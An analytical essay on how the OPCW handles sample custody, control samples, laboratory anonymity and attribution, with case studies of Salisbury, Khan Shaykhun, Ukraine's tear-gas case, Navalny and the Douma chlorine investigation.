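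On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that Russia had obtained confidential information from a Swiss laboratory that had tested the Salisbury samples. He said that a laboratory report dated 27 March showed traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. According to RFE/RL, he also said that the United States, Britain and other countries had BZ in their arsenals, and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever developed it. If BZ had poisoned the Skripals, Russia would have seemed less likely to be responsible.

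The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He said that the chemical was 3Q, a precursor of BZ. The OPCW Laboratory had put it in the control sample, and two designated laboratories had correctly reported it. It was unrelated to the Salisbury samples, in which the laboratories had identified only the nerve agent. TASS, the Russian state news agency, carried the same explanation from Marc-Michael Blum, who headed both the OPCW Laboratory and the Salisbury team.

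The explanation is convincing. Control samples were an established part of the procedure, and the OPCW had used them in its 2003 exercise, so it did not invent them to answer Lavrov's claim. Two laboratories detected 3Q, as they should have if both had received it in a control sample. This showed that they could find a chemical the OPCW knew was there, and it did not undermine the Novichok result.

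Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, complained that the OPCW's report never mentioned the discovery. Üzümcü said that the report did reflect the laboratories' findings on 3Q. Every member state had been entitled to see the full report, but the public had only the summary and could not judge who was right. The strongest proof would have been the laboratory's own report, showing which coded vial contained 3Q, together with the OPCW's record of what it had put in that vial. But the OPCW did not share the laboratories' full reports even with its members, to protect the laboratories' identities.

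It is unclear how Lavrov obtained his information. The failed intrusion came only a day before his announcement, and the timing alone does not prove a connection. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Peter Wilson, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, called the disclosure a breach of the Convention.

The choice of control chemical made the result easier to misunderstand or misrepresent. A precursor of a known incapacitating agent is a realistic test of a laboratory's skill, but the result looks incriminating when someone quotes it without saying that it came from the control sample. An innocuous control would be harder to use as propaganda, but it would also be a weaker test.

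### Whether to name the laboratories

Before Lavrov's announcement, Russia had asked the OPCW to name the laboratories that had worked on the Salisbury samples, and the OPCW had refused. Journalists then approached the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, whose spokesman replied that its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes him as saying, "We cannot say or confirm or deny anything." So a laboratory that might have been able to correct a false claim had to stay silent.

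Anonymity helps protect the laboratories from interference. A government that knows where its samples have gone can put pressure on the laboratory or its host country, or try to hack the laboratory's computers. The car park incident shows that this danger was real. Anonymity also makes it harder for two laboratories to find out that they are both involved and align their results.

But keeping the laboratories' names secret leaves an accused state, and the public, unable to check them for conflicts of interest. Üzümcü assured members that the Secretariat had done the Salisbury work without involving other states. Yet the designated laboratories are largely state institutions, and Britain's Porton Down is one of them. Without a list of names, outsiders have to trust the OPCW that Britain was not checking its own findings. Al-Bab argues that the organisation was built on the assumption that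 people would trust qualified experts, and that its lack of transparency made it easier for activists to imagine the worst.

The OPCW's communication policy made this worse. The Secretariat does not respond publicly to member states' statements and prefers to clarify matters in Council meetings and briefings. Lavrov's account therefore circulated for four days before the OPCW explained the control sample.

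Secrecy is most valuable while laboratories are still working, when pressure could change a result. It matters less afterwards, although naming a laboratory could still expose it to retaliation and make it reluctant to accept the next case. The OPCW could strike a better compromise by publishing the laboratories' results with names removed and revealing which coded vials were controls and blanks. Anyone could then have looked up 3Q and seen where it came from. Some instrument data might have to stay secret, since experts could recognise a laboratory by its equipment. The OPCW could also promise never to use laboratories from the accusing or the accused state, which would remove some of the suspicion without identifying any laboratory.

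### The American condition

Such a promise would conflict with American policy. When the US Senate approved the Convention, it attached Condition 18, which bars any sample taken on American soil from leaving the country for analysis. Livermore said the condition was meant to protect the commercial secrets of American chemical companies. The United States therefore needed two designated laboratories of its own to satisfy the treaty, and Livermore joined an army laboratory at Edgewood, Maryland, as one of them.

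Two American laboratories can technically satisfy the two-laboratory rule and catch each other's accidental errors. But if inspectors took samples in the United States to investigate an accusation against the US government, both laboratories would belong to the accused. Disguised controls would make falsification harder, but other states would still have good reason to doubt a negative result, and they could not remove that doubt by sending a reserve portion of the sample to a laboratory abroad.

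China, India, Russia and South Korea also had two laboratories each on the March 2026 list, so in principle they too could demand that samples stay in the country, though one of India's laboratories did not have the required grades. A poor grade could also leave the United States with only one laboratory able to receive authentic samples. Livermore's last three grades were B, A and A, and a C in its next test could lead to its suspension. If that happened, the United States could not comply with both Condition 18 and the treaty.

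## Using samples that the investigators did not collect

Seals, blanks and a second laboratory protect a sample only after an inspector has it. If a rescue worker gives an inspector a jar of soil and says it came from a bomb crater, these safeguards cannot show whether it came from there, or whether someone added something to it before handing it over. Investigators of the Syrian war often faced this problem because fighting kept them away from the sites. It also arises in Ukraine, where soldiers and police reach a trench long before inspectors do.

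### What can stand in for custody

The FFM ranks evidence partly by how many hands it has passed through. In the OPCW's (2017) report on the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, the top class contained first-hand testimony and biomedical samples taken in front of the team. Samples that witnesses had collected came next, if testimony, documents, photographs or video supported them. The lowest class contained poorly supported samples, uncorroborated testimony, material from the internet and information from governments, whether accusing or accused.

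Investigators have several ways to make up for missing custody, and each leaves something open:

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | One group can no longer invent or plant all the evidence | All the sources may have visited the same staged scene |
| Blood or urine drawn in the team's presence | Nobody can have swapped or spiked the sample | It does not show where or how the person was exposed |
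| An interview with the person who took the sample | It ties the sample to a place and a time, and lets the team look for contradictions | A careful liar can be consistent |
| Metadata of photographs and video | They help to date and locate the sampling | People can edit metadata, and a genuine film can show a staged event |
| Chemical traits that are hard to fake | They can link a sample to a particular stock of chemicals, even if its custody is poor | They do not show who released the chemical |

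Independence is hard to establish because five witnesses may all be repeating what one person told them. The JIM, the joint UN and OPCW body that named perpetrators until 2017, checked for such circular reporting before it counted one source as support for another. The IIT, which has named perpetrators since 2019, based its first conclusions on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of everything it had gathered, according to the OPCW (2020).

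A positive laboratory result on a donated sample may not be enough to establish chemical weapons use. When the FFM investigated an attack of 30 March 2017 on the town of Ltamenah, it could not visit the site and received environmental samples from others (OPCW, 2017). The samples contained sarin, but the mission could not establish "with absolute certainty" that anyone had used a chemical weapon, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). It was much surer about Khan Shaykhun, which was attacked five days later, mainly because of blood samples that its own staff had seen drawn.

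### Khan Shaykhun without a site visit

Early on 4 April 2017, people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in Idlib province outside government control, began to collapse with breathing difficulties and muscle spasms. The FFM later identified about 100 deaths and at least 200 others who survived acute exposure.

Two members of the team left The Hague the next morning. On the way they learned that pathologists in a neighbouring country were about to autopsy three people who had died after crossing the border, so they changed course and attended that night. On 8 April the team visited three hospitals in the same country.

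The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) never went to Khan Shaykhun. At first it had no permission, and travelling through an active war zone was dangerous. A visit also became less useful each day the site went unguarded. The Director-General finally ruled a visit out because the FFM only had to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, and by then even the Syrian government did not dispute that sarin had been present.

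The blood samples reached the OPCW by several routes:

| Who took the blood | People | Positive for sarin or a similar substance |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists at the autopsies, with the FFM watching | 3 | 3 |
| Medical staff treating or sampling survivors, with the FFM watching | 11 | 8 |
| Idlib Health Directorate, in opposition territory | 7 | 7 |
| Syrian American Medical Society, a medical charity | 7 | 4 |

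One of the survivors who tested negative appeared to have ordinary trauma injuries. The negative result is reassuring, because a test that was positive for everyone from the town would be suspect.

The FFM was then able to check some of the blood that it had not seen drawn. Two of the donated samples were labelled with the names of people whose blood the FFM already had, or could obtain, under its own custody. DNA analysis showed that each donated sample came from the same person as the matching FFM sample, and all four samples were positive. The FFM concluded that the other nine positive samples from the two medical groups were also credible.

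Two DNA matches are only a small check on eleven positive samples. If five of the eleven had been fakes and the FFM had picked two at random, the chance that both would be genuine would have been 6/11 × 5/10, or about 27%. The selection also wasn't random, because it depended on which names happened to match. The DNA results make wholesale fabrication unlikely, but the FFM went too far when it wrote that it "confirms" the exposure of the remaining people. It did not need those people to make its case, because it had seen samples taken from eight living people and three dead.

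The soil came from the Syrian Civil Defence, the rescue organisation known as the White Helmets. The man who had taken the samples attended the handover, described each one and gave an interview, supported by photographs, a few days later. Two designated laboratories found sarin in soil from the crater. Only one found a trace in soil from 50 metres away, and both found only related compounds at 100 metres. Five items of clothing from a medical facility contained no sarin.

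The FFM interviewed 34 people and received 415 photographs and 178 videos. It did no forensic analysis of the metadata, an omission that mattered because it relied heavily on pictures to support the samples. The JIM later partly made up for this by having forensic institutes examine more than 250 photographs and videos from Khan Shaykhun and a second case.

### The Syrian government's own samples

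On 18 June 2017 the FFM collected portions of another set of samples from a government research centre in Barzah, Damascus. Syrian officials said an unnamed volunteer from Khan Shaykhun had supplied the samples, and provided a video of the sampling. The chain of custody was no better than for the White Helmets' soil, and arguably worse, because the FFM could question the White Helmets' sampler but not the volunteer.

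The government's laboratory had found sarin in two soil samples from the crater. The OPCW Laboratory found it too in a quick screening, and also detected sarin on two pieces of metal from the crater. Designated laboratories had not yet tested this set when the FFM published its report, so the results had not been through the full procedure. They still matter a great deal, because the accused government's own laboratory had found the same agent as its accusers in material the government had obtained itself.

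Al-Bab (2017) rightly concluded that there was no longer any point in talking about hoaxes, or about bombs hitting stores of disinfectant or fertiliser. But the Syrian samples did not settle who was responsible, because the government maintained that someone else had released the sarin.

### Comparing the sarin with Syria's stockpile

Chemical analysis provided the strongest answer to doubts about custody. When Syria gave up its declared stockpile in 2014, the OPCW kept samples of a sarin precursor, an ingredient used to make sarin, before the rest was destroyed. These samples gave investigators a reference that no one in Khan Shaykhun could have tampered with.

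According to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017), a laboratory compared five of the stockpile samples with the results from Khan Shaykhun. Chemicals carry impurities that depend on how they were made, and some of these remain in the finished product. One impurity appeared in all five stockpile samples and in the samples from the town. The laboratory tested whether it could have arisen in other ways. It also found two other types of impurity in the samples from the town that form when sarin is made from the Syrian material. The Mechanism concluded that the precursor used to make the sarin had very likely come from Syria's stockpile.

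To fake this match by spiking soil, a forger would have needed sarin made from the Syrian government's precursor, or from something chemically very close to it. Obtaining that sarin is far harder than breaking a seal, so a chemical fingerprint can partly make up for poor custody.

The inference has two limits. First, the JIM wrote that the impurities "are believed to be unique" to the Syrian stock, but it described no comparison with precursor from other countries' programmes. Second, a match shows where the precursor came from but not who used it, because someone could have stolen it before the stockpile left Syria. The JIM acknowledged this, stating that its finding concerned only the precursor's origin.

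### How the JIM reached its attribution

The JIM began with eight possible explanations and examined three in depth: that an aircraft had dropped a chemical bomb, that someone had set off a device on the ground to incriminate the government, and that an air strike had hit a store of toxic chemicals. It interviewed 17 more witnesses.

The storage theory had the least support. The JIM located a house that an armed group had reportedly used to store munitions and barrels, and an expert judged the damage consistent with an aerial bomb. But the samples that the Syrian government had taken at the house contained neither sarin nor its breakdown products.

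The evidence about the aircraft was mixed. Several witnesses had seen or heard one. Two authenticated videos, filmed between 06:42 and 06:52, showed plumes from explosions and recorded the sound of an aircraft, but none of the plumes rose from the crater where the sarin was released. Syrian flight records showed government jets in the air at the right time, but attacking other places. One pilot said he had come no closer to the town than 7 to 9 kilometres, and a flight map showed an aircraft about 5 kilometres away. A weapons expert said that a bomb released at those distances could hit the town, depending on height, speed and flight path.

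The government also contradicted itself. In April it said publicly that its air force had bombed Khan Shaykhun with conventional weapons around noon. An air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

On 26 October 2017 the JIM reported that it was "confident" that Syria was responsible, but acknowledged in the same report that it had found no specific information confirming whether a jet from the suspected airbase had attacked the town. It based the attribution on the crater, the origin of the precursor, the timing and the presence of Syrian aircraft nearby, taken together. That is reasonable, but the attribution gives the accused more to dispute than the finding that sarin was used does.

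### The Russian and Syrian objections

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, noted that Syria denied the attack with active support from Russia and Iran. Russia and Syria objected to both the evidence that chemical weapons were used and the attribution of the attack, and their objections weaken the attribution much more than the evidence of use.

**No site visit.** Critics said that inspectors who had never seen the crater could not know what had happened there. The JIM replied that someone had disturbed the crater and then filled it with concrete, and that an armed group on a UN terrorism list controlled the town. By the time the JIM started work, a visit would have revealed little about the crater, though it might have helped investigators find more witnesses and trace the munition fragments. The lack of a visit hardly affects the finding that people were exposed, because the bodies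 and the patients were in another country.

The JIM's decision not to take samples at Sha'irat, the suspected airbase, is harder to defend. Its team visited in October 2017 but said it had little chance of finding a trace of sarin on a base of about 10 square kilometres without knowing where to look. The team was already there, though, and a positive result would have been powerful evidence, even though a negative one would have meant little.

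The objection that the chain of custody was broken is correct about most of the soil and about the blood that the medical groups supplied. The FFM wrote that it could not verify the entire chain. Its best answer is the blood that it watched staff draw, which is enough to show exposure without any of the donated material.

Some donated samples did give contradictory results. The JIM noted one patient whose blood tested negative but whose urine contained a breakdown product of sarin, a combination that its medical experts called impossible. It attributed this to cross-contamination during sampling. The FFM's results show the same combination in a second patient, whom the JIM did not mention. The FFM had already rightly treated both cases as inconclusive and left them out of its count.

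The munition fragments had a weaker chain of custody. Unidentified people had recovered them from the crater, and the JIM accepted that this reduced their value as evidence. One object looked like a type of filler cap that the JIM had been told was unique to Syrian chemical bombs. Because the chain of custody was missing, an opponent can say that someone brought the object from elsewhere, although photographs taken only hours after the attack show such a cap in the crater.

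**Sources linked to the opposition.** The FFM found many of its witnesses through the White Helmets and other organisations working in opposition areas. People who had lived under government bombardment had reason to blame the government, so the FFM compared their accounts with one another, with medical records and with laboratory results. It also interviewed two witnesses presented by the government, whose account differed, and reported that account separately because the team could not corroborate it. This was fair, but with only two such witnesses, the FFM's narrative of the morning still depends on a one-sided pool. The witnesses' politics cannot, however, explain the sarin found in blood that was drawn in front of the team.

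Russia did not object in principle to evidence from an interested party. In the case of Umm Hawsh, a village near Aleppo, it gave the OPCW a mortar shell containing traces of sulfur mustard, as The New Arab reported in *UN: Sarin gas found in Khan Sheikhoun probe samples*. Investigators did not visit Umm Hawsh either, and the JIM blamed Islamic State for the attack. If donated evidence and the lack of a site visit invalidated the Khan Shaykhun finding, they would also invalidate the Umm Hawsh finding.

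The Syrian government argued in a report to the JIM that the crater was staged. It claimed that someone had set off a small explosive charge on the road beside a container of sarin, then planted fragments to suggest a bomb. As evidence, it cited missing parts, such as the tail fins, and live sarin still in the ground ten days later.

The JIM asked three specialist institutes and two individual experts about this. They replied that a charge big enough to make the crater would have done more damage around it. A metal cabinet 3 to 5 metres away had no significant holes, the crater had no raised rim, and a large piece of metal was buried too deep for a surface explosion. One expert found no tool marks that would suggest someone had dug the hole and put the metal in. Satellite images showed no crater the day before. A bomb could explain the sarin in the ground at least as well as a small container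 could.

Most of this analysis relied on photographs of a site that one institute thought had been disturbed. The same institute could not rule out other causes, and the JIM wrote that a device on the ground was less likely but not impossible. Staging the attack would also have required obtaining sarin made with Syrian precursor and killing about 100 people with it, without any witness reporting the preparations.

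The strangest unresolved discrepancy is in the hospital records. The JIM found that 57 of 247 patients had apparently been admitted before the attack, 10 of them to a hospital 125 kilometres away. The obvious explanation is chaotic record-keeping during a mass poisoning, but the JIM did not investigate and said it could not determine whether the discrepancies came from poor records or from staging. It should have asked the hospitals how staff had recorded the times. Because it didn't, it could not answer its critics on this point, though the discrepancies are too weak to outweigh the evidence from the crater and the chemical analysis.

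### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine invites the OPCW into the country, but the samples from Illinka, in which laboratories found the tear gas CS, came from Ukraine, one side in the war. The OPCW had to rely on Ukraine's records and witnesses for what happened to them before the handover. Swissinfo's *Tear gas used on Ukraine battlefield, chemical weapons agency finds* reported that the team had no mandate to assign blame.

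Ukraine has since blamed Russia for the Illinka attack. It published a national investigation of the attack on 17 November 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*. Stol.it's *Russland setzte Tränengas gegen ukrainische Truppen ein* reported that investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped the grenade, and that they found a video of the drop on Telegram. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reported that they also traced this type of grenade from a Russian state manufacturer through a military arsenal to units at the front. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using such munitions.

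The Ukrainian foreign ministry says that the OPCW's Technical Secretariat supported the investigation and confirmed that its procedures met OPCW standards. Confirming the procedures does not endorse the conclusion, and the attribution remains Ukraine's own. As with the sarin precursor in Syria, the grenade's origin does not identify who used it, because armies capture each other's weapons. The drone video is more useful for identifying the user, if its authenticity and location can be confirmed.

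The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported that on 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons and asked for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW. Russia's deputy representative at the OPCW, Azar Dzhioev, answered that the accusers had no convincing evidence and were manipulating facts (Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия*, 2026). His answer does not address the laboratory results. Russia has made accusations too, telling the OPCW that it found smoke grenades containing the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukrainian positions (ТВ Центр's *Москва представила в ОЗХО новые данные о химоружии Украины*). That evidence also comes from a party to the war, so it needs the same independent testing.

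### Navalny in 2020 and 2026

The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia in August 2020, and an air ambulance took him to Berlin two days later. Germany asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. Hospital staff drew Navalny's blood and urine under the OPCW team's supervision in early September, so this time the team did not have to rely on anyone else's samples. Designated laboratories found that he had been exposed to a nerve agent that was not on the treaty's lists but was similar to Novichok agents that were.

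Russia denied poisoning Alexei Navalny, and doctors who had treated him in Omsk, Siberia, said they had found no poison. The OPCW's custody of the samples was as good as it could be, but it began more than two weeks after he collapsed and in another country, so the samples could show what had poisoned him but not where. A later poisoning in Germany is a poor explanation for his illness, though, because he collapsed before he left Russia.

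Navalny died in a Russian prison colony on 16 February 2024. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that they had detected epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog, in samples that his family had taken out of Russia (The Insider, *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*). Experts in the five countries worked independently and considered poisoning highly probable, according to Press.lv's *Россия направила в Организацию по запрещению химического оружия ноту*.

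All the samples came through the family, so agreement among five countries does little to rule out a problem with them. The accusing governments could strengthen the chemical evidence by letting the OPCW send portions of the samples, with blanks and controls, to designated laboratories outside their own countries. Those tests would not establish what happened to the samples before they left Russia. For that, investigators would need the family's account of how it obtained them and, ideally, a DNA comparison like the one the FFM used for Khan Shaykhun.

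Russia rejected the accusation in a note to the OPCW and argued that the OPCW should not discuss toxins because they belong under the Biological Weapons Convention. The legal argument is weak because both treaties cover toxins. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its effects, whatever its origin, and its lists include the toxins ricin and saxitoxin.

Britain has formally notified the OPCW of the use of a banned toxin and in 2026 imposed sanctions on developers of Novichok and epibatidine, according to Радио Свобода's *Британия ввела санкции против разработчиков "Новичка" и эпибатидина*. Germany and 14 other states have called for a transparent investigation. Russian investigators attributed the death to a combination of diseases. They had access to the body and the prison's medical records, the evidence that could best test the five governments' claim.

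## Deciding whether a weapon was used: Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, dozens of people died in an apartment block in Douma, a besieged town about 10 kilometres north-east of Damascus. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the block's rooftop terrace with its nose in a hole in the concrete. A similar cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a hole in the ceiling, in an empty building a few hundred metres away.

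The FFM had to decide whether anyone had used a chemical weapon in Douma. It had no evidence as clear as the sarin in the blood of the Khan Shaykhun victims. Laboratories found no nerve agent, any chlorine gas had dispersed before the inspectors arrived, and Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and rescue workers had staged the whole event.

### Two weeks to reach the buildings

On 10 April the Secretariat told Syria it planned to send a team, Syria asked for one the same day, and Russia promised to help. The full team was in Damascus by 15 April, according to OPCW (2018), but could not enter Douma for almost another week. Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines, explosives and fighters in hiding. On 18 April a UN security party went ahead to look at two sites and encountered a hostile crowd, gunfire and a grenade. The incident reportedly killed two people and injured a Russian soldier.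 The FFM reached the apartment block on 21 April and the bedroom on 25 April.

The FFM's account of the first week does not support the Arms Control Association's suspicion, in *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame*, that Russia and Syria were trying to impede the investigation, because the UN's own security department agreed with the warnings. The delay still harmed the investigation, since government forces had begun taking over the town on 8 April and Russian military police guarded both buildings by the time the inspectors arrived.

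The team brought back more than 100 samples and chose 31 for a first round of testing: 20 environmental samples and 11 of blood plasma. It interviewed 34 people, 13 in Damascus and 21 in an unnamed neighbouring country. Al-Bab (2018) noted that investigators collected 12 of the biomedical samples themselves and received another 31 from third parties. The OPCW told Syria that it intended to exhume bodies from mass graves and began to prepare, but the exhumations never took place. The mission therefore had no autopsy evidence, whereas in the Khan Shaykhun case it had watched three autopsies.

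### How sure the OPCW was, and of what

The interim report of July 2018 left nearly every question open. The mission issued its final report on 1 March 2019, after adding toxicological and ballistic analyses, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019). The IIT later examined the same questions before it named a perpetrator, and published its results in OPCW (2023).

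| | FFM, July 2018 | FFM, March 2019 | IIT, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent | None detected | No finding of use | No result supports it |
| Chlorine | Chlorinated chemicals at both sites, meaning still unclear | "Reactive chlorine", "likely molecular chlorine" | Chlorine gas at both sites |
| The cylinders as its source | Under study | "Possible" | Reasonable grounds to believe so |
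| Chemical weapon used | Under study | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds |

In 2019 the FFM concluded that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had attacked Douma with a toxic chemical. Such qualifications quickly get lost, as in the headline of DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019), which replaces "reasonable grounds to believe" with "confirms".

The FFM did not explain clearly enough how several uncertain findings supported a firmer conclusion. It was more confident that someone had used a weapon than that the cylinders had released the chlorine, and it wrote that it could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical. Without the cylinders or the deaths as evidence, chlorine residues in a building do not show that anyone attacked it. The FFM also had witnesses who described an attack, and all its evidence together may well have met its standard of proof.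 But the IIT had to supply much of the reasoning four years later.

Some critics attacked the procedure instead. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objects that the Convention requires a final report within 30 days of a team's return, whereas the FFM took more than nine months. But that deadline comes from Part XI, which did not govern the FFM. The delay may be a fair complaint against the OPCW, but it is not evidence of what happened in the two buildings.

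### What chlorine leaves behind

Sarin leaves breakdown products and traces on blood proteins that have few innocent explanations. Chlorine gas, by contrast, reacts with almost anything and disappears within hours. It leaves chlorinated organic compounds, which form when chlorine atoms attach to substances in wood, concrete or cloth, but household bleach can produce many of the same compounds. The FFM's term "reactive chlorine" covers chlorine gas, the active ingredient of bleach, and hypochlorous acid, which forms when chlorine meets water.

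In the first round of tests, at least one of the two laboratories reported chlorinated organic compounds in 12 of the 20 environmental samples. Both reported the same compound in only one sample, a piece of wood from under the cylinder in the bedroom. For several samples of concrete and fabric, one laboratory listed a range of chlorinated compounds and the other listed only the explosive TNT. The interim report did not explain the difference. The laboratories may have searched for different things, or one may have used a more sensitive method. Either way, testing by two laboratories gave less protection against error here than it did for sarin.

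Critics focused on the amounts. In an internal protest that later leaked, an inspector objected that most of the compounds were present only in parts per billion, in some cases one or two, and that bleach could have produced them. The FFM concluded that the compounds do not occur naturally and that their levels showed contact with reactive chlorine, but this did not rule out bleach as the source.

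The IIT tried to distinguish chlorine gas from bleach with the help of a chemist who had not worked on the case before. Phenols, which occur in wood and some building materials, can pick up chlorine atoms one at a time, and each atom makes the next harder to attach. Bleach can add up to three, producing trichlorophenol. The IIT found no scientific record of bleach adding a fourth to produce tetrachlorophenol, so it treated that compound as a sign of highly concentrated chlorine gas. Tetrachlorophenol is also a contaminant in the wood preservative pentachlorophenol, but the laboratories did not find the preservative alongside it.

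Conifer wood from the apartment block's basement and from the bed contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, which forms from a natural component of resin. According to the IIT, chlorine gas is the only chemical that would produce both by itself.

One laboratory then treated some of the collected wood with concentrated chlorine to see how much more trichlorophenol could form. The amount rose fivefold in the samples that had already been most exposed and a hundredfold in the least exposed. If the treatment converted everything that chlorine could convert, the most exposed wood already contained about 20% of the possible trichlorophenol and the least exposed about 1%. In the apartment block, wood from floor level had been more heavily exposed than wood from about 2 metres up, which is consistent with chlorine being 2.5 times as heavy as air.

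The best evidence against bleach may be a video filmed about an hour after the attack, which shows a white coating that looks like frost on the rooftop cylinder. Pictures from the next day show yellow paint instead. Liquefied gas cools sharply as it escapes, so frost would mean that the cylinder had just emptied fast. Investigators cannot identify the gas from frost, but pouring bleach on a cylinder would not produce frost. A forensic laboratory also found that the green coating on a copper wire in the room below matched exposure to chlorine gas, not natural corrosion.

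The IIT's chemistry still has gaps:

- At the apartment block, the tetrachlorophenol came from a piece of concrete that a third party had picked up on 8 April. A designated laboratory received it on 24 July. The IIT reconstructed its custody for those months, but the FFM's own concrete sample from the edge of the hole contained only trichlorophenol. In the bedroom, by contrast, the FFM itself collected the pillow cover and paint chips that contained tetrachlorophenol.
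- The IIT describes no test in which a laboratory soaked similar concrete, wood or cloth in bleach. Such a test would have been stronger evidence than the absence of a published one.
- The chemistry chapter gives no concentrations, so outsiders cannot judge the objection about parts per billion. The one control sample it describes, street debris from 20 metres away, contained no reportable chlorinated phenols. That is useful for concrete, but not for working out what a pillow or a bed in Douma normally contains.
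- Before the attack, nobody had published research on bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol occurring together in chlorinated wood. The IIT argues that a forger could not have known to fake the combination, which is fair. It also means that scientists had little independent experience of how reliable the combination is.

Even so, for the bleach theory to be true, a forger would have had to treat concrete, bedding, paint and heavy timber in two buildings, using more than one chemical on the conifer wood, without knowing which pieces the inspectors would take. Soaking the bedding in bleach would probably have washed out most of the chlorinated phenols. Chlorine gas is the only proposed source that explains the residues, the copper and the frost together.

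### Whether the deaths fit chlorine

Footage from the apartment block shows bodies lying close together, some with foam around the mouth. Chlorine smells strongly and burns the eyes, so people usually run from it, and the fluid in the lungs that causes foam can take hours to build up. In June 2018, members of the FFM consulted toxicologists from the German armed forces. According to leaked minutes, the toxicologists saw no correlation between the symptoms and chlorine, and thought it very unlikely that victims would have gathered in the middle of the apartments when cleaner air was so near. The FFM mentioned later consultations with toxicologists in its final report but left this one out. It acknowledged that it could not tie the symptoms to a chemical, but it should also have told readers that experts had argued against chlorine, the leading candidate.

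The IIT gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who was new to the case. It counted 43 named dead: 17 women, 7 men and 19 children. It answered the point about timing, though its toxicology chapter did not mention the German consultation. At 25 to 50 parts per million (ppm), fluid builds up in the lungs over three to four hours. Above 400 ppm, people die within minutes. The IIT put the concentration in the block at 1,000 ppm or more. In two computer models of the gas, escape became almost impossible after about 20 seconds from the third floor and 60 seconds from the second, and every floor was lethal within three minutes.

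The residents' movements help explain where they died. Many had sheltered in the basement from conventional bombing. People in Syria had learned from earlier chemical attacks to climb, because the gas sinks, but in Douma the cylinder was on the roof. Most of the dead lay on the first and second floors and on the stairs. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay" (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*).

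By a rough calculation, one cylinder could have held enough chlorine to kill people in the building. The FFM's measurements suggest a capacity of 100 to 120 litres. At the usual filling limit, a 100-litre cylinder holds about 125 kilograms of liquid chlorine, which becomes about 43 cubic metres of gas on a warm evening. Spread evenly, that gas would bring 43,000 cubic metres of air to 1,000 ppm. A three-storey block contains only a fraction of that volume, so the gas could have been lethal even if the cylinder was partly empty or much of the gas blew away.

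The IIT does not explain where the figure of 1,000 ppm came from, which weakens it. If it came from the models, it depends on the assumption of a rapid release, which it is supposed to help prove. The IIT also describes models that varied how full the cylinder was, but then writes that every simulation released the same amount of chlorine at the same rate.

The IIT saw pinpoint pupils, a classic sign of nerve agent poisoning, in images of the victims, but it does not explain how chlorine would cause them. Its toxicologist also went too far in concluding that the laboratory data, including blood samples, supported only chlorine. The plasma tests found no relevant chemicals at all, which is evidence against a nerve agent, although the plasma came from survivors. The IIT acknowledged that none of the symptoms is unique to chlorine, so the medical evidence shows that chlorine could have killed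 these people, but the conclusion that it did depends on the chemistry.

### Whether the cylinders fell or someone placed them

Each cylinder came with a metal harness that had wheels, lifting lugs and tail fins. Al-Bab (2019) took the fins as confirmation that someone had adapted the cylinders as weapons, since fins steady a falling object. The IIT also matched a thick metal plate from the terrace to plates from earlier chlorine attacks in Ltamenah and Saraqib. These parts show what the cylinders were for, but someone staging the scene could have salvaged a harness from an earlier attack, and the IIT did not treat the harness as decisive.

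An "Engineering Assessment" by a member of the OPCW's own staff, which the IIT received in 2019, concluded instead that someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand. According to the assessment, a cylinder dropped from 500 metres or more should have gone right through the terrace at the apartment block, so the hole there was probably older. It also said that the cylinder in the bedroom could not have fitted through the hole there with its valve intact, and it found no way for the cylinder to have bounced onto the bed.

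The FFM had asked three outside experts, who all concluded that the cylinder had made the hole in the terrace, but did not publish their full reports. The IIT commissioned drop tests and new simulations. Its experts also identified the main flaw in the argument about the terrace, which is the unexplained minimum drop height of 500 metres.

Ignoring air resistance, a falling object's speed is √(2gh), where g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the height of the drop:

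- From 500 metres, it lands at about 99 m/s.
- From 175 metres, it lands at about 59 m/s.
- From 16 metres, it lands at about 18 m/s.

The IIT's ballistics expert matched the hole in the terrace to an impact at about 55 m/s, which corresponds to a drop from about 175 metres with air resistance. At 99 m/s the cylinder would have carried more than three times as much energy, so the staff member's calculation is a good argument against a high drop but not against a low one. The 16 metres is roughly the height difference between the bedroom's roof and the only taller building close enough to drop a cylinder from. In the tests, a cylinder that fell flat from that height did not break through reinforced concrete.

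Other damage to the terrace and the cylinder suggests an impact. The steel bars in the concrete bend down into the building, the cylinder bears the imprint of a metal mesh that lay on the terrace, and its valve broke off. The walls lack the pattern of fragments that an explosion would leave. Laboratories found TNT, but they also found it in the basement and the street, so it probably came from the wider bombardment.

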